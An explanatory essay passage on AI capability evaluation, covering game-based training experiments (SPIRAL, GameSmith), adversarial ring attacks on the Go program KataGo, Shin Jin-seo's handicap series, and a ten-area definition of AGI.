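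Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, compared eight open models on large sets of exam-style questions, on dialogue games such as Taboo, and on tests modelled on human psychology. Logical and causal reasoning correlated with success at both the questions and the games, while working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with the games. Larger models mostly did better at everything, so size could explain part of these correlations, but not all of them, because two models with about 70 billion parameters did equally well on the questions and very differently on several games. The models answered without reasoning at length first, so current reasoning models might show a different pattern.

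A more recent comparison covers five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) ranks them on dialogue games and on four other measures, using Kendall's τ. Five models form ten pairs, and

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 10.

| Compared with the dialogue games | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (people's votes on chat answers) | 0.60 | 8 of 10 |
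| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 0.40 | 7 of 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 0.20 | 6 of 10 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts on the web) | 0.00 | 5 of 10 |

Each row differs from the next by a single pair of models. Two unrelated rankings of five models would still reach a τ of 0.60 or more about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders). Much of the disagreement came from one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, which ranked third in the games and 91st on LMArena. The paper calls the figures descriptive.

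None of these three studies includes a test of fiction. The experiments on fiction described earlier suggest at best a loose link between writing skill and general capability. Newer models are better at writing to a requested length, which looks like part of a general improvement. But trained writers went from rejecting AI prose to slightly preferring it after researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the books of individual authors, and that training probably did not make the model better at mathematics.

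### Does practice at games improve other skills?

A training experiment can show whether playing games makes a model more capable, which a correlation can't. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card game) and a simple trading game. Each model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. It received a reward only for the result, and it saw no mathematics problems during training.

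One side often has an advantage, as the first player does in tic-tac-toe. Liu and colleagues therefore judged each result against the average for that game and that side:

advantage = result − average result for this side.

If the first player averages 0.4 points, subtracting that average makes a win count as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

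The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. As a control, Liu and colleagues trained other copies of the same models to imitate 25,000 games that a larger model had played.

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
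| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

In other controls, the model played a different opponent instead of a copy of itself. Training against an opponent that moved at random failed. Training against a fixed model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, helped less than self-play, apparently because the model being trained found its opponent's weaknesses and then had little left to learn.

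The large gains all went to base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The last two models in the table had already learned to follow instructions or reason at length, and they gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. The games may therefore have taught the base models mainly to use what they already knew. Liu and colleagues found some of the same habits in the models' games and mathematics. Late in training, for example, the models worked through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. A model could also learn that habit from other training that rewards careful reasoning.

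Skill also carried over from general training to games. Liu and colleagues tested models against Gemini 2.0 Flash in six games, three of which they had not used in training. The smaller Qwen base model won 18.7% of its matches on average before self-play and 59.5% after. An instruction-tuned model without their game training, presumably the ordinary assistant version of the same Qwen model, won 57.6%.

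Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, added the most important control, a group trained on something other than games. They had one language model write 26 new two-player games and a second model program each game again from its written rules. They discarded any game whose two programs ever produced different results. The models trained on games first learned to copy the reasoning and moves of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and then trained by self-play. The control group learned to copy the same amount of text from Qwen3-32B, taken from its solutions to problems in mathematics, logic and spatial reasoning. The scores are averages over 13 benchmarks.

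| Model | Before | Copying non-game reasoning | Copying SPIRAL's three games | Copying the new games | New games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Copying a stronger model's reasoning on non-game material raised the smallest model's score by 15.3 points, and copying its reasoning on the new games raised it by 17.0. Most of the improvement therefore came from studying the stronger model's reasoning, whatever the subject. When Li and colleagues kept the moves but removed the reasoning, the score dropped to 28.8, far below where the model had started. Self-play then added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. For Mistral-Nemo, the non-game material was clearly better than any of the games.

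Games had a small advantage for the other three models. It was largest in mathematics, where the smallest model scored 45.7 after the new games and 40.6 after the non-game material, even though 43% of that material was competition mathematics. The mathematics score after SPIRAL's three games was only 39.6. Li and colleagues think the new games did better because their betting and trading involve more arithmetic. Increasing the number of kinds of game from 4 to 23, with the amount of play held constant, also raised the average score from 59.1 to 63.5.

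Hu and colleagues found a narrower effect when they trained an existing assistant model on small versions of Sokoban and Tetris. Sokoban practice raised its score on a simulated shopping task from 7.0% to 19.1% and improved its planning in most versions of a block-stacking puzzle. Its school mathematics score stayed at about 89%, where it had little room to rise, and its score on writing database queries fell from 25.0% to 17.5%.

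All these experiments used small models and tiny games, so they are a poor guide to what a model would gain from mastering StarCraft. The benefit also seems to depend on reasoning in words, which AlphaStar never did. None of the experiments tested fiction.

### How a weak player can beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. The best programs have been stronger than any person since about 2017. KataGo, the strongest program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself and searches through possible sequences of moves before each move.

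*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program built only to beat KataGo. It played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves, much like the exploiters in AlphaStar's league. KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a closed ring, and the attacker learned to exploit this. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring around some of the attacker's stones, surrounds the ring from outside, and captures all of it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to escape.

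The attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that examined 4,096 continuations before each move, far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level. The attack could still succeed when KataGo examined ten million. One of the paper's authors, a strong Go player, learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer. Yet a novice can be taught to defend against it.

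Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

1. KataGo's developer had started a small share of its training games, at most a few in a thousand, from positions typical of the attack.
2. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against that attacker.
3. They replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small patches, with a transformer.

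The first two defences worked against the attackers that KataGo had trained on, and then failed against new ones:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Continuations KataGo examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, first new attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds, second new attacker | 42% | 65,536 |

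The attacker in the third row needed less than 5% of the computing that went into the program it beat. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The variations look almost the same to a person, but KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings rather than the general pattern. The transformer, which played at a professional level, also lost to ring attacks, so the type of network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it.

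The attackers could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond in any position, which a human opponent can't do. The tests also date from 2024, and later versions of KataGo may hold up better. But the weakness remained after more search, greater strength in ordinary play and nine rounds of deliberate repair. AlphaStar's league used a similar process of attack and repair, and grandmasters still beat AlphaStar with cannon rushes.

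### Shin Jin-seo's series against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) calls it the first official series that a person has won against the program. The conditions favoured Shin in several ways:

- He started each game with two extra stones on the board, a lead of about 18.5 points.
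- He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).
- KataGo could weigh about 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, so it was still playing at full superhuman strength.

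International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after a mistake in one corner, then won the second by 4.5 points on 19 July and the third by 11.5 points two days later. Since he began about 18.5 points ahead, KataGo gained roughly 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third.

Shin beat KataGo without steering it into a strange position. In the second game he followed a standard opening sequence of more than 50 moves that professionals have studied for years. It settled a quarter of the board early and left KataGo less room to create complications. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice, even with two extra stones. Before the series he had called an even game impossible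 to win, and afterward he said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with the two-stone handicap.

A much weaker player who knows about the rings may be able to beat KataGo without the head start that the best player in the world needs to beat it with good Go. Such a weakness would be very surprising in a human professional, who has long since learned to see when a group is in danger. A win rate against ordinary opponents is therefore weaker evidence of understanding for a program than for a person.

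### Ten abilities instead of one feat

One response is to test a range of abilities instead of single feats. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Gary Marcus, the sceptic in the 2027 wager, is one of its 33 authors. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. The list has ten areas, and each counts for 10% of the total score.

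| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

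Each area contains narrower abilities with their own tests. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer these tests to large tasks because a system can succeed at a large task by using a strong ability to make up for a missing one. AlphaStar, for example, made up for poor scouting with precise control and well-practised openings.

Neither playing StarCraft nor writing a novel is on the list of abilities. StarCraft would draw on planning and adaptation (both listed under reasoning), spatial memory, visual processing, and speed, which includes reaction time and moving a virtual mouse accurately. AlphaStar would score close to zero because it can't read a question. The writing score covers only clarity, organisation and sentence structure, so GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing without having to write a book. A novel would also require planning, an understanding of what other people think, the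 ability to come up with ideas, and memory of everything that has happened so far. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, which both a long novel and a long game require, although notes and other parts of a harness can partly make up for this.

Unlike the older markers, the definition doesn't demand feats that almost no adult can manage. But its ten areas come from patterns in human test scores, and machine abilities may group together differently. Equal weighting is also a choice, and it gives 90% to a system with full marks in nine areas and no ability to remember anything new. That score overstates how close the system would be to a capable adult in most jobs. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its 57% doesn't describe the models of late 2026.

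### Did the goalposts move?

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their definition partly because they consider AGI "a constantly moving goalpost". They think the criteria keep changing as machines master tasks that people once thought required human intelligence. If so, a sceptic can dismiss any test once a machine passes it.

The reply is that each time an AI has passed such a test, we have learned something about the test. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* says that AlphaZero plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi at a superhuman level but can't play a game it hasn't trained on. The article proposes giving a system a game's rules, in plain English, only when play begins. Togelius and colleagues ask for something similar with video games.

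AlphaStar's record gives little support to the complaint about moving goalposts. In 2016, three years before AlphaStar reached grandmaster, AI Impacts had asked for a machine that plays from video and beats the best players half the time. People who say AlphaStar missed this milestone are using the original wording. If anything, the standard became easier, since DeepMind had planned to offer colour pixels as input but then declared its own benchmark met with a system that read unit data.

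OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions under rules that everyone knew in advance. Critics objected at the time that it played with 17 heroes instead of 117, and no later system has removed that limit. Their objection shifts the goalposts only if the original goal was to win the restricted game.

The second view fits both systems better. AlphaStar succeeded without scouting well, and OpenAI Five succeeded without the communication that human teammates need, so neither game tested those abilities as well as researchers had hoped.

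Lowering one's opinion of a test after such a result can be perfectly rational. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is generally intelligent, and that a generally intelligent system would pass the test 90% of the time. If a narrow system would pass only 1% of the time, a pass raises the 10% to

0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 91%.

After watching a few narrow systems succeed, the same person might put such a system's chance of passing at 60%. A pass would then raise the 10% estimate only to 14%.

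This argument works because AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were plainly narrow, so it doesn't give sceptics a reason to discount every future pass. If a general model beat StarCraft professionals from video, at human speed and without special training, years of StarCraft practice couldn't explain the win. A sceptic could still look for an unsuspected weakness like KataGo's. But dismissing the result only because a machine achieved it is what Hendrycks and colleagues complain about.
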